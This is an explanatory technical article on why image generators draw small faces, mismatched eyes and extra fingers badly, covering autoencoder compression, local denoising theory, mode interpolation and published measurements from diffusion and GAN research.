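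*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 17,700 faces in everyday photographs. A face recognition network turned each original face and its copy into two lists of numbers, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for a perfect match. Resizing the photographs to 1,024 pixels without compressing them left the score at 1. The table gives the average similarity at that size. LlamaGen and Open-MAGVIT2 are tokenizers for autoregressive generators.

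| Autoencoder | Shrinks by | Faces under about 50 pixels | About 50–100 pixels | Over about 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| SDXL | 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Open-MAGVIT2 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Open-MAGVIT2 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| LlamaGen | 8 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| LlamaGen | 16 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

SDXL's autoencoder preserves large faces well but changes a 64-pixel face considerably before the denoiser runs. Stable Diffusion 3.5's autoencoder preserves most of the small face, and FLUX.1's does slightly better, averaging 0.96 over all sizes. Compression therefore caused much of the melted look of faces generated in 2022 and 2023. When a model with a newer autoencoder draws a 64-pixel face badly, the denoiser is the more likely cause.

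The two versions of LlamaGen give the clearest evidence that compression causes the loss of detail, because they share a design but compress images by different amounts. Shrinking the image by a factor of 8 instead of 16 more than triples the similarity between the smallest reconstructed faces and the originals.

The scores have two weaknesses. First, they measure whether the copy still looks like the same person, so a sharp, well-formed face that looks like a stranger's would score badly, although nobody would call it an artifact. Second, the researchers had to enlarge most of the photographs, which were smaller than 1,024 pixels. An enlarged face has less fine detail to lose than one photographed at full resolution, so the scores probably make all the autoencoders look better than they are.

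Autoregressive generators are further limited because their tokens come from a fixed codebook. Nvidia's codebook has 196,560 entries, so each token carries about 17.6 bits. The 16 tokens that cover a 64-pixel face therefore carry about 280 bits, or 35 bytes, while the uncompressed face takes up 12,288 bytes.

### From 4 channels to 32

The developers of latent diffusion knew about this loss of detail from the start. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, reports that shrinking a picture by a factor of 4 to 16 worked best. Training was slow with less compression, and at a factor of 32 the lost information limited the quality. The paper also warns that reconstructing the picture from its compressed form can limit results in tasks that need fine accuracy.

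Researchers usually measure reconstruction with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / mean squared error )

Here 255 is the largest value a pixel can have. A score three decibels higher means about half the squared error. Scores can be compared only if they were measured on the same test pictures.

SDXL kept the 4-channel design and improved the training. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) reports 24.7 decibels on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, against 23.4 for Stable Diffusion 1 and 24.5 for Stable Diffusion 2. Extra channels helped much more. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) changed only the number of channels in Meta's generator and measured 28.64 decibels with 4, 30.95 with 8 and 34.00 with 16. They observed that the 4-channel version lost detail most noticeably in small objects. Going from 4 to 16 channels cut the typical error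 from about 9 brightness levels out of 255 to about 5. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports 25.12, 26.40 and 28.62 decibels for the same three channel counts on its own test, and the model's developers chose 16 channels.

The gains since then have been smaller. Going from FLUX.1's 16 channels to FLUX.2's 32 added only 0.4 decibels on the standard ImageNet photographs, as measured in *RoAR-VAE* by Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026). *KVAE* (2026) quotes figures showing a gain of 1.5 decibels on pages full of small lettering, which suffers from the same loss as small faces. Training also matters when the number of channels stays the same. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) compares several 16-channel autoencoders that shrink pictures eightfold, and Qwen-Image's own did better than those from FLUX and Stable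 Diffusion 3.5 on every measure.

PSNR is a poor guide to small faces, though, because it averages over the whole picture. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored only 1.7 decibels higher than SDXL on the face photographs at 1,024 pixels, but the similarity of the smallest faces was 0.86, compared with 0.50 for SDXL.

### Why a more faithful latent can be harder to generate

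A latent with 16 channels preserves more detail than one with 4, but using 100 would not necessarily improve the image, because the denoiser has to generate every number the decoder needs. The Stable Diffusion 3 paper found that larger denoisers benefited more from extra channels. A latent can also hold a detail in a form that is hard for the denoiser to learn.

Yue and colleagues trained the same kind of diffusion model on latents from each of eight autoencoders, using the same pictures and number of training steps, and averaged each model's scores on three tests of prompt-following. Five of the eight are shown here.

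| Autoencoder | PSNR | Average generation score |
|---|---|---|
| VA-VAE | 26.26 | 61.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.58 | 54.59 |
| FLUX.1 | 31.08 | 52.90 |
| FLUX.2 | 31.52 | 62.73 |
| RoAR-VAE | 32.88 | 63.86 |

VA-VAE made the worst copies of the five, yet the model trained on its latents beat the one trained on FLUX.1's by almost nine points. *DiffusionBench* (2026) found a similar mismatch using FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones (lower is better). A generator trained on FLUX.2's latents scored 1.37, while one trained on Qwen-Image's scored 3.01, even though Qwen-Image's autoencoder makes more faithful copies.

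The explanation that Yue and colleagues propose starts from the noise. The numbers in a latent vary a lot from picture to picture in some directions and very little in others. For a direction with variance ν, at noise level t, the ratio of signal to noise is

(1 − t)² · ν / t²

Generation runs from t = 1, pure noise, to t = 0, the finished latent. If ν = 2, the signal overtakes the noise at t = 0.59. If ν = 0.02, it does so only at t = 0.12, near the end. Diffusion models also tend to learn high-variance directions first. An autoencoder trained only to copy images accurately can store an eyelid in a low-variance direction, where its own decoder can easily recover it but the denoiser learns it late or badly. RoAR-VAE's training adds noise to the latent and requires other networks to recover both the picture and its general content from the result. This encourages the encoder to put useful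 information where noise is less likely to obscure it. The theory fits the results, but Yue and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation.

None of these generation scores measures small faces. Prompt-following tests mostly check whether the right objects are present, so a team that chose its autoencoder by such scores alone could pick one that blurs fine detail. *i1* (2026) reports, for example, that VA-VAE did as well as its rivals on most tests but came last on long passages of text, scoring 0.126 against 0.211 for FLUX.2 and 0.266 for Qwen-Image. The three rank in the same order on how faithfully they reconstruct images. They probably rank the same way on small faces, which need detail on a similar scale.

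Some developers now try to avoid the compromise. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses separate latents for general content and for texture. The content latents make the texture latents easier to generate, so the developers could retrain FLUX.2's autoencoder to reproduce texture more faithfully.

### A face is 0.4% of the picture

Small faces also have little influence on training. A 64-by-64-pixel face covers 0.4% of a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture and the same share of the latent, or 64 of 16,384 cells. A single eye covers about 0.006%. Training counts every cell equally, so a 1% improvement in the sky can outweigh completely fixing the eye.

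The problem affects the autoencoder's training as well as the denoiser's. In *InsightTok*, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on a tokenizer that shrinks pictures 16-fold. They located the faces in the training pictures, passed each face and the tokenizer's copy of it through a recognition network, and added the difference between the results to the training loss. They did the same for lettering. Average face similarity rose from 0.29 to 0.36. The new losses helped this tokenizer more than extra capacity did, since quadrupling the number of entries in its codebook without them raised similarity only to 0.31.

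A second experiment showed that the encoder loses the detail and the decoder could not restore it. When the researchers applied the new losses to the decoder alone, in a smaller trial, similarity rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. When they retrained the whole tokenizer, it reached 0.35.

Some of the gain may come from the measurement itself, because the training loss and the similarity score both use the same family of face recognition networks. Generated pictures provide better evidence. The researchers trained two autoregressive generators in the same way, one with the new tokenizer and one with LlamaGen's, and used both to generate crowds of up to twenty people. On a different measure of face quality, the generator with the new tokenizer scored 23.33, compared with 22.29 for the other. Emu3, an older model that shrinks pictures only eightfold and uses about eight times as many tokens, scored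 slightly higher, at 23.70.

Giving small faces too much weight makes the rest of the picture worse. When every face counted equally, similarity rose further, to 0.42, but the quality of the rest of the picture fell by 1.24 decibels. Yue and colleagues therefore weighted each face by its area, which brings back part of the original bias. In the finished tokenizer, the similarity for small faces was only 0.16.

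Results from SDXL hint that denoisers also handle small faces poorly. Podell and colleagues trained a second denoiser, the refiner, only on high-quality pictures and on the 200 lowest of the 1,000 noise levels, where fine detail takes shape. They found it improved human faces and detailed backgrounds. Both denoisers share one autoencoder, so the improvement must come from better latents. In a comparison that also included two older models, people chose the refined pictures 48% of the time and the unrefined ones 37%.

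### More pixels help only up to the training size

Generating a larger picture gives each face more cells. At 2,048 pixels on each side instead of 1,024, the same face gets four times as many. But a denoiser is trained only on certain sizes. SDXL was trained for 600,000 steps on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and another 200,000 at 512 by 512, before a final stage at about 1,024 by 1,024. In the first stage, a face one sixteenth as wide as the picture was only two cells across.

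*One Small Step in Latent, One Giant Leap for Pixels* (Razin, Kazantsev and Makarov, 2025) tested how SDXL performs beyond its training size by generating 100 pictures at each of three sizes. A GPT-based vision-language model checked the pictures and reported no artifacts at 1,024 pixels, artifacts in 9% of pictures at 2,048, and in 19% at 4,096. The most common were merged objects, wrong anatomy and merged limbs. Distorted faces appeared in 0, 1 and 1 pictures, so the test provides very little evidence about faces in particular. The researchers had also told SDXL to avoid a "poorly drawn face" and "bad limbs".

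The audit's result of zero at 1,024 pixels is hard to believe. The eleven human raters mentioned earlier saw anatomical errors in nearly all of SDXL's pictures of people. The audit's prompts also covered landscapes, animals and objects, but the gap is very large. *SalArt-VQA* found that cautious automated judges avoid false alarms largely by missing real artifacts. Even with a perfect judge, finding no artifacts in 100 images would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

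The upward trend is more credible than the individual percentages because other evidence supports it. *PixelRush* (2026) reports that SDXL produces unnatural textures and repeated objects when it generates large images directly. Its FID rose from 73 at 2,048 pixels to 154 at 4,096. Generating above the training size gives each face more pixels but makes the whole picture less reliable.

### Generators that work directly in pixels

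A model without an autoencoder loses no detail before the picture reaches the denoiser, but it needs more computation. The 2021 latent diffusion paper compared both kinds of model on 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet pictures, using the same amount of computation. After two million training steps, the pixel model's FID was 38 points worse than that of a model whose latent was eight times smaller in each direction. In another test, people preferred the latent model's enlargements of small pictures to a pixel model's 71% of the time. But the paper also notes that SR3, an earlier pixel-based model for enlarging pictures, could produce more coherent fine structures, while the latent model was better at realistic textures. This would be consistent with the decoder filling in plausible texture but losing exact shapes.

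In 2025 and 2026, several research groups returned to working directly on pixels, using transformers that read the raw picture in large patches. If a patch is 16 by 16 pixels, the small face still has only 4 by 4 tokens, as in Stable Diffusion 3, but the network receives all 768 colour values of each patch. This removes the autoencoder's limit on detail, but the face still accounts for only 0.4% of the loss, and the denoiser has to learn fine texture that a decoder would otherwise supply. It is reasonable to hope that these models will draw small faces better, but that won't be established until someone compares crowds drawn by two generators of equal size and training, one with an autoencoder and one without.

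### Redrawing a face at a larger size

Users of open models can repair small faces without any new training. A face detector finds each small face, and the software cuts out a square around it, say 128 pixels wide for a 64-pixel face, and enlarges the square to 1,024 pixels. The face is now 512 pixels across and gets 4,096 cells instead of 64. The software adds a moderate amount of noise to the latent, and the generator removes it, redrawing the face as if it were a close-up. The software then shrinks the new face and pastes it into the original picture.

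*Boosting Latent Diffusion with Flow Matching* (2023) includes a small demonstration of why this works. An autoencoder introduced clear artifacts into a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. The artifacts diminished when the researchers first enlarged the picture to 1,024 pixels by simple interpolation, which adds no information. Face repair also helps because the generator works at a size it has trained on, with the face filling a large part of the frame.

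The method makes up a new face guided by the smudge, because the first pass never drew a face to recover. Too little noise leaves the smudge in place, and too much can change the person's expression, age or identity. The generator also receives only the cut-out square, so the light on the new face may not match the rest of the scene. The pasted pixels lose their sharpness if the whole picture goes through the autoencoder again, for example for another edit.

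## Mismatched eyes and extra fingers: parts drawn without reference to each other

Lost detail explains smudged eyes in a crowd, but it doesn't explain why a sharp, full-size portrait has one brown eye and one blue. Each eye can look right on its own, and the error appears only when someone compares the two. Similarly, all the fingers on a six-fingered hand can be well drawn, with joints and nails in the right places. The two main explanations researchers give are that the network draws regions that are far apart in the image too independently, and that it blurs the boundaries between different kinds of valid picture.

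### Eyes and earrings in GAN portraits

The most detailed measurements of eyes come from the years before diffusion models. In *Exploiting Visual Artifacts to Expose Deepfakes and Face Manipulations*, Matern, Riess and Stamminger (2019) noted that generated faces often had irises of different colours, which is rare in people. They tested faces from ProGAN, an early GAN from Nvidia, and Glow, a different type of model that also turns random numbers into a face in a single pass. Their software found the circle of each iris, averaged its hue, saturation and brightness, and added up the differences between the two eyes.

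This simple total separated generated faces from real ones with an AUC of 0.76 for ProGAN and 0.70 for Glow. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen generated face scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A trained classifier with more colour features reached about 0.80 for both generators. Many of the generated faces therefore had eyes that matched as well as those in real faces.

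StyleGAN2 mostly fixed mismatched eye colours. Hu, Li and Lyu (2020), in *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, looked at the bright reflections on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When a person faces the camera and the lamps are far away, both corneas reflect almost the same scene. The researchers overlaid the bright spots from the two eyes and divided the area of overlap by the total area covered. Real portraits mostly scored high. StyleGAN2 portraits scored clearly lower, because the spots often differed in number, shape or position. The test can wrongly flag a real photograph if a lamp is very close to the face or lights only one eye.

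Generated faces also had irregular pupils. A real pupil is round, or elliptical when the camera views it from an angle. In *Eyes Tell All*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) fitted an ellipse to each pupil and measured how closely the outline followed it, using 1,600 real faces and 1,600 StyleGAN2 faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. This measure separated real from generated faces with an AUC of 0.91, although the researchers used only faces whose pupils the software could extract, and some eye diseases also make real pupils irregular. An irregular pupil is an error within one eye, so poor coordination between the eyes can't fully explain it, but the two pupils of a generated face often differed in shape too.

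The evidence for mismatched earrings consists of examples. The website Which Face Is Real? tells visitors to look for different earrings in the left and right ears, and for glasses whose frames change style from one side to the other. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* includes a figure by the image forensics researcher Hany Farid that magnifies a mismatched pair of earrings in a GAN portrait.

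Guo and colleagues blame these errors on the lack of physiological constraints in GANs, and Hu, Li and Lyu similarly blame a lack of understanding of anatomy. This is true but doesn't explain much, because StyleGAN2 had no rule about eye colour either and still learned to match it. A more likely reason it matches colours better than reflections is that colour fills the whole iris, while a reflection covers a few pixels and varies a lot between real portraits.

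### Eyes in diffusion portraits

Researchers have measured diffusion portraits less thoroughly, and the results are hard to compare with the older ones. In *Eyes don't lie*, Kawar, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the geometry of the eyes, using 3,128 real and 3,470 generated faces. It separated StyleGAN2 faces from standardised studio portraits with an AUC of 0.99, and faces from text-to-image diffusion models from more varied photographs with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86. When the researchers pooled the collections, the AUC fell to 0.66 to 0.67.

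The real photographs also changed between the tests, so these figures don't establish that diffusion models draw better eyes than StyleGAN2. The most informative feature was vertical misalignment between the eyes, and according to Farid's article, StyleGAN's training lines up the eyes of every face horizontally at the same two positions. Some of the near-perfect score may therefore come from how StyleGAN2 frames a face.

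In 2024, Kevin Pimbblet and Adejumoke Owolabi at the University of Hull compared the light reflected in a face's two eyes, using measures that astronomers apply to galaxies, such as how concentrated and how asymmetric the light is. Faces from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion prompted the idea, according to *The key to detecting deepfakes may lie within deep space*. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Want to spot a deepfake?* shows a series of generated eyes with reflections that differ between left and right. Pimbblet warned that the method was "not a silver bullet" because it misses some generated faces and flags some real ones, as 404 Media's *an astronomy technique could detect deepfakes through peoples eyes* reports. A newer detector from Fei et al. (2026), in *Exploring Specular Reflection Inconsistency for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, uses reflections from more of the face than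 the eyes, and also works on faces made by diffusion models.

The guide *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) lists misaligned and non-circular pupils among the errors of current generators. It also includes a real photograph of Joe Biden in which his eyes look black and hollow only because the resolution is low.

The best figure for the error rate comes from *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026). Human annotators found structural errors, which include misaligned eyes, in 8.2% of faces from a diffusion model trained only on portraits. The faces were 64 by 64 pixels, too small to compare reflections or pupil outlines.

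Advice to the public has moved away from such details. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) warns that many people rely on visual rules that date from less sophisticated systems. PetaPixel's *You're Trying to Spot AI-Generated Faces Wrong* (2026) recommends judging the face as a whole instead of looking for a sixth finger or a floating earring.

### How a local denoiser assembles a picture

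The theory of Kamb and Ganguli gives a precise account of how a diffusion model could draw parts that don't belong together. It starts from the perfect denoiser, which can only copy because it gives each training picture a single weight for the whole grid. Kamb and Ganguli then ask what the best possible denoiser would be if each pixel could depend only on a small window around it. For a pixel p, the estimate becomes

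x̂₀(p) = Σᵢ Wᵢ(p) · xᵢ(p), with Wᵢ(p) proportional to exp( −‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ · xᵢ‖²_Ω(p) / 2(1 − ᾱₜ) )

The only change is the subscript Ω(p), which restricts the sum of squared differences to the window around p, so every pixel now has its own set of weights. The feedback that pulled the whole sample towards one training picture still operates, but separately in each neighbourhood. One corner can therefore converge on training picture 12 while the opposite corner converges on picture 900.

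Suppose the training set has equal numbers of brown-eyed and blue-eyed faces, and each window fits only one eye. If the random noise on the left looks slightly more like a blue eye, the weights there shift towards the blue-eyed faces, and each step strengthens the shift. The noise on the right may look more like a brown eye. If nothing else linked the two sides, half of the finished faces would have mismatched eyes, even though every window would look like part of a real face.

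This denoiser can still place a patch only where it occurred in training. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so Kamb and Ganguli also derive a version in which the sum runs over every training patch from every position. A patch from the left of one picture can then appear on the right of another. Most convolutional networks fill the area outside the picture with zeros, which provides some information about position near the edges. The theory includes a correction for this.

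Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic, and their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. With windows of three by three pixels, the local denoiser can produce any picture in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the window around it. A straight white band two pixels wide qualifies because each of its pixels has six white pixels in its nine-pixel window, but a band one pixel wide doesn't, because its pixels have only three. The perfect denoiser could make only two pictures, while the number the local one can make grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

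### Why trousers get a third leg

The windows in a real network shrink during denoising. Kamb and Ganguli measured how strongly a trained network's output at the central pixel responded to changes in each input pixel. Early in denoising, pixels across a wide area had an effect. In roughly the last third, that area was less than about five pixels wide in every network they tested.

Five pixels is narrow even in their small pictures, about 30 pixels across. Two strips of cloth farther apart than that can't influence each other within a step. The early steps have wider windows but leave only a rough layout. If that layout contains an ambiguous patch between two trouser legs, the later steps sharpen it into whatever its immediate surroundings make most likely. That may be another leg, because no calculation at that stage includes the total number of legs.

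The trained networks produced trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. Starting from the same random noise, the theory predicted many of the same errors in the same pictures. This is unusually strong evidence for the theory because its formula contains no trained network. Its only adjustable part is the window size at each noise level, which the researchers set to match the networks.

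They measured the overall match with r², the share of the variation between pixels that the prediction explains. The paper's abstract gives medians between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best network on each of four picture collections. It lists 0.95 for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but the detailed results give 0.90. Both figures are high for predictions of individual pictures.

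On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the U-Net matched the version of the theory in which patches stay in their original positions. The researchers suggest that the network learned to use position because eyes, noses and mouths always appear in about the same place. The U-Net also produced better-formed faces than a simpler convolutional network whose receptive field covered only about half the width of the picture.

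Portraits usually have the right number of eyes even when the eyes don't match, possibly because eyes appear in predictable positions. A network can draw an eye in each position without comparing the two, so their colours or reflections may not match. Fingers have no such fixed positions, because hands turn, open and close. The theory is only a plausible explanation for mismatched eyes, because Kamb and Ganguli don't test them and most of the eye measurements above come from GANs, which don't remove noise in steps.

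### What attention changes

Most large generators use attention, which lets distant regions affect each other directly. Kamb and Ganguli compared their local theory with a U-Net with attention layers that someone else had trained on CIFAR10. Across 100 pictures, the local theory's predictions had a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser's. The local theory left 23% of the variation unexplained, compared with 5% or 10% for networks without attention.

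In the largest group of pictures, the network with attention appeared to start from the same mosaic and form a coherent object from it, with a smoother background. Of the remaining pictures, some were as incoherent as the mosaic, and others showed a sensible object that looked little like the predicted mosaic.

The drop to 0.77 suggests that attention makes distant parts fit together better, but that much of the picture still follows local rules. The drop is weak evidence about large transformers. An r² computed over pixels depends mostly on broad areas of colour and is a poor measure of whether a dog has four legs or five. Kamb and Ganguli tested a U-Net with some attention added, which produced pictures 32 pixels wide, and did not test large transformers, latent diffusion models or text prompts.

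Transformers still make this type of error. In several tests, FLUX.1, which uses a transformer, drew bodies with visible defects in about half its pictures of people. Its attention layers may not learn to coordinate the parts of a body well enough, but there could be another cause. Some transformers also rely mostly on nearby parts of the image when they draw lettering, as a later section explains.

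### Samples between two kinds of picture

Aithal, Maini and colleagues propose a different cause in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024). They argue that diffusion models sometimes produce samples that fall between two neighbouring modes (clusters of similar training examples), where no real examples exist.

The simplest case is a training set of two single-pixel "pictures" with the values +μ and −μ. The formula for the perfect denoiser gives them two weights, whose ratio is exp( 2√ᾱₜ · μ · xₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) ). The weights add up to 1, and the estimate is μ times the difference between them, which works out as

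x̂₀ = μ · tanh( √ᾱₜ · μ · xₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) )

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1, and the factor in front of xₜ sets how steeply. With μ = 1, the slope at the midpoint is 0.67 when ᾱₜ = 0.25, 4.7 when ᾱₜ = 0.81, and 99.5 when ᾱₜ = 0.99. By the last steps, the curve is almost a vertical jump from one training value to the other. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so a trained denoiser smooths out the jump.

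Suppose the network can't learn a slope above 10, and the pixel is at 0.05 when ᾱₜ = 0.99. The perfect denoiser would return 0.9999, but the network returns tanh(0.5), or 0.46. If this is the last step, the sample ends up at 0.46, roughly halfway between the midpoint and the nearer training value. If the sampler takes one more step, at ᾱₜ = 0.999, the pixel first moves to 0.33, where the network returns 0.997 even with its limited slope. More steps should therefore leave fewer samples between training values.

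Aithal and colleagues found this pattern in a similar experiment. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples, some of which fell in the gaps between the clusters. These stray samples became rarer with more training data, with more steps, and when the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4. No samples fell in the gaps when the sampler used the exact formula instead of the network's estimate, so the rounding in the network was responsible. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples lay only between nearest neighbours.

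### From numbers to shapes and hands

It is less certain that this extends from single numbers to pictures. Aithal and colleagues made a set of black-and-white pictures with three columns, where a triangle could appear in the first, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third. Each shape had an even chance of appearing, and no picture contained the same shape twice. A diffusion model trained on these pictures drew two of the same shape in about 5% of the pictures it generated.

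Ordinary interpolation can't produce this result. Averaging a picture with a square at the top and another with a square at the bottom gives two faint grey squares, but the model drew two solid white ones. The researchers argue that the model interpolates between the numbers inside the network. In their two-dimensional map of the U-Net's most compressed layer, pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with one at the bottom. Such maps distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive. A simpler explanation is locality, meaning that the top and bottom of the column may each have developed a square without enough influence on each other.

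For hands, they trained a model on 5,000 photographs from 11k Hands, a collection of pictures of 190 people's hands against a plain white background. The model drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The researchers were surprised that the hands weren't blurred or otherwise broken. Of about 130 pictures they labelled, 40 had the wrong number of fingers. They compare an extra finger to a second square, but they didn't show that six-fingered hands lie between two groups of real hands inside the network.

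They did show that these errors can be detected during generation, because the estimate of the clean picture keeps changing in a faulty sample instead of settling before the end as it normally does. A filter based on these changes removed 80% of the faulty hands and kept 81% of the good ones. On the toy data, it removed about 95% of errors and kept at least 95% of valid samples. Mode interpolation predicts an unstable estimate, but a local denoiser might also produce one for a patch that could become either a finger or background.

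Each explanation has one experiment in which the other cause is absent. Kamb and Ganguli's formula contains no neural network and therefore no rounding, yet it produces three-legged trousers, so locality alone can cause wrong counts. In the three-cluster experiment, the samples are single numbers with no distant regions to coordinate, so rounding alone can cause impossible values. Both causes could operate in a model that draws hands. To compare them directly, researchers could train the same network with and without attention on the same images of hands, then count the fingers in the images each version generates.

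### More steps don't fix the fingers

If samples get stuck between modes because the last steps are too coarse, more steps should reduce errors. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*. They trained diffusion models on three collections with strict rules: toy shapes; rendered scenes with at most one mug, one apple and one clock; and 5,050 photographs of hands with exactly five visible fingers. Other networks then counted the objects or fingers in the generated pictures. For hands, a filter first set aside pictures too blurred or deformed to count.

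The table gives their results for a standard deterministic sampler and for the original diffusion sampler, which adds fresh random noise at each of 1,000 steps. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Sampler | Toy shapes with wrong count | Hands too deformed to count | Hands with wrong count | Wrong count among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, 25 steps | 3.5% | 18.1% | 13.0% | 15.8% |
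| Deterministic, 50 steps | 2.8% | 12.5% | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| Deterministic, 100 steps | 2.3% | 10.6% | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| Random, 1,000 steps | 0.6% | 2.4% | 10.8% | 11.0% |

Using more deterministic steps improved the toy shapes, as mode interpolation predicts. The error rate for mugs, apples and clocks also fell, but only from 10.0% to 8.9%. Hands with the wrong number of fingers became slightly more common. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies in complicated pictures.

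A more ordinary explanation for most of the increase is that extra steps turned many deformed hands into clear ones, some of which had the wrong number of fingers. Among the hands clear enough to count, the error rate barely changed. Other tests that count only clear errors could easily show a similar increase.

This counts against the simplest form of mode interpolation as the main cause of extra fingers. If the final steps were too coarse, taking four times as many steps should have helped. Locality gives no reason to expect that improvement, since smaller steps don't widen the area that affects each pixel. The random sampler did do better, but it used ten times as many steps and also added fresh noise at each one, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The fresh noise may give a wrong finger more chances to disappear.

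Fu and colleagues also generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer trained on a large collection of captioned pictures. Using more steps or a more accurate solver produced trends similar to those in small U-Nets trained on a few thousand hands, so the pattern isn't limited to those smaller models.

Training a model to generate a mask along with each picture reduced the errors. The mask is a plain outline of the hand, and the model denoises it together with the picture. At 100 steps, the share of hands with the wrong number of fingers fell from 14.6% to 10.5%, and the share of deformed hands fell from 10.6% to 2.3%. The outline has the same number of fingers as the picture but no skin texture or shading, which may make that number easier to learn.

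Despite this improvement, FID, for which lower is better, rose from 25.2 to 34.7. In the original model, FID had improved from 29.9 at 25 steps to 25.2 at 100, while miscounted hands became more common. A developer who chose between these models by FID alone would pick the one that makes more mistakes with fingers.

### Too many ways to vary

Sobieski and colleagues analyze the same errors using local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways a picture can change slightly and remain the same kind of picture. If every training picture contains a dot on a horizontal line, the dot can move only along the line, so the dimension is 1. If the dot can be anywhere on the page, the dimension is 2. A hand can bend each finger, turn, or have darker skin, but it can't gradually gain a finger. They argue that faulty pictures appear where the model has learned extra directions of change,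 such as gradually adding a finger.

They estimate the dimension with the quantity that the denoiser already minimises in training. They add a small amount of noise to a finished picture and measure the squared error of the network's estimate:

dimension ≈ average of ‖ε − ε̂‖², at a very low noise level

In most directions, noise turns the picture into something that the model wouldn't produce, so the denoiser can remove the noise. But noise that moves the dot slightly along its line gives another picture that the model could produce, so the denoiser can't detect it. Each number in the noise has a variance of 1, so each such direction adds about 1 to the average error. The total error therefore estimates the number of these directions.

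The researchers generated 128 hands and had people label the faulty ones. They then compared how well local intrinsic dimension and two other signals separated good hands from faulty ones. The other signals were instability in the estimate that Aithal and colleagues use, and how much the finished picture changed after a slight change to the starting noise. Local intrinsic dimension separated the hands best, and it was higher for the faulty ones.

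They then used it to correct pictures during generation. For a short interval near the end, their method calculates which small changes would lower a picture's estimated dimension and adjusts the picture in that direction. It leaves pictures alone if their estimated dimension is already below a threshold. The table shows the share of pictures with structural errors, as judged by people who didn't know which method had produced each picture. The SDXL figures come from 64 pictures.

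| Pictures | Usual sampling | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3% | 9.0% |
| Human faces | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Animal faces | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Toy shapes | 25.8% | 9.4% |
| Hands from SDXL, one prompt | 77.1% | 53.1% |

The result for hands is impressive because the correction needs no retraining, labels or information about fingers. The improvement for animal faces is small enough that it could be due to chance. With SDXL, the researchers first searched for a prompt that often produced faulty hands, so 77.1% isn't SDXL's usual error rate. They also found no single setting that worked for all of SDXL's pictures, so they had to tune the correction for individual examples.

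They think the reason is that SDXL's pictures are so varied. A normal hand in front of an intricate pattern can have as high a dimension as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain wall, so a high dimension alone doesn't show that there is a mistake. In a model trained only on hands against white, a high dimension has few other causes.

The correction's success doesn't settle which cause produces the errors. Sobieski and colleagues show mathematically that it pushes samples towards peaks of probability, so it should remove samples that fall between modes. It could also remove a finger that a local denoiser had added, if six-fingered hands are less probable. The correction can fix the number of fingers even though it comes late in the process, which agrees with both accounts, since each places the decisive errors in the later steps.

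Attention's role is unclear here too. The researchers also tested an existing method that adjusts how sharply attention focuses during generation. It left the error rate for hands at 29.3% and raised the rate for toy shapes from 25.8% to 55.5%. Adjusting a finished model's attention this way evidently can't replace training the model to coordinate the parts.

### Do hands suffer from poor training data?

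A popular explanation for bad hands is that hands are small in a typical training photograph, and a cup, a pocket or another hand may hide some of the fingers. Aithal and colleagues mention this hypothesis, along with another that hands are difficult because they have many joints and poses. Another explanation is that captions may not describe the fingers, as in "a man drinking coffee".

All of these explanations are plausible. A small hand, like a small face, contributes little to the training error. If photographs often show only three or four fingers, a network trained to imitate them should sometimes draw that many. This would explain missing fingers better than extra ones, although two overlapping hands could look like one hand with too many fingers.

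But experiments with hands show that models can make this error even when their training pictures are good. In the collections that Aithal and colleagues and Fu and colleagues used, the hands were large, clear and fully visible. Fu and colleagues had also removed unsuitable photographs, so every hand in their collection had exactly five fingers. The models trained on these collections still generated hands with the wrong number of fingers. Missing descriptions can't have caused those errors, because the models generated the hands without any text.

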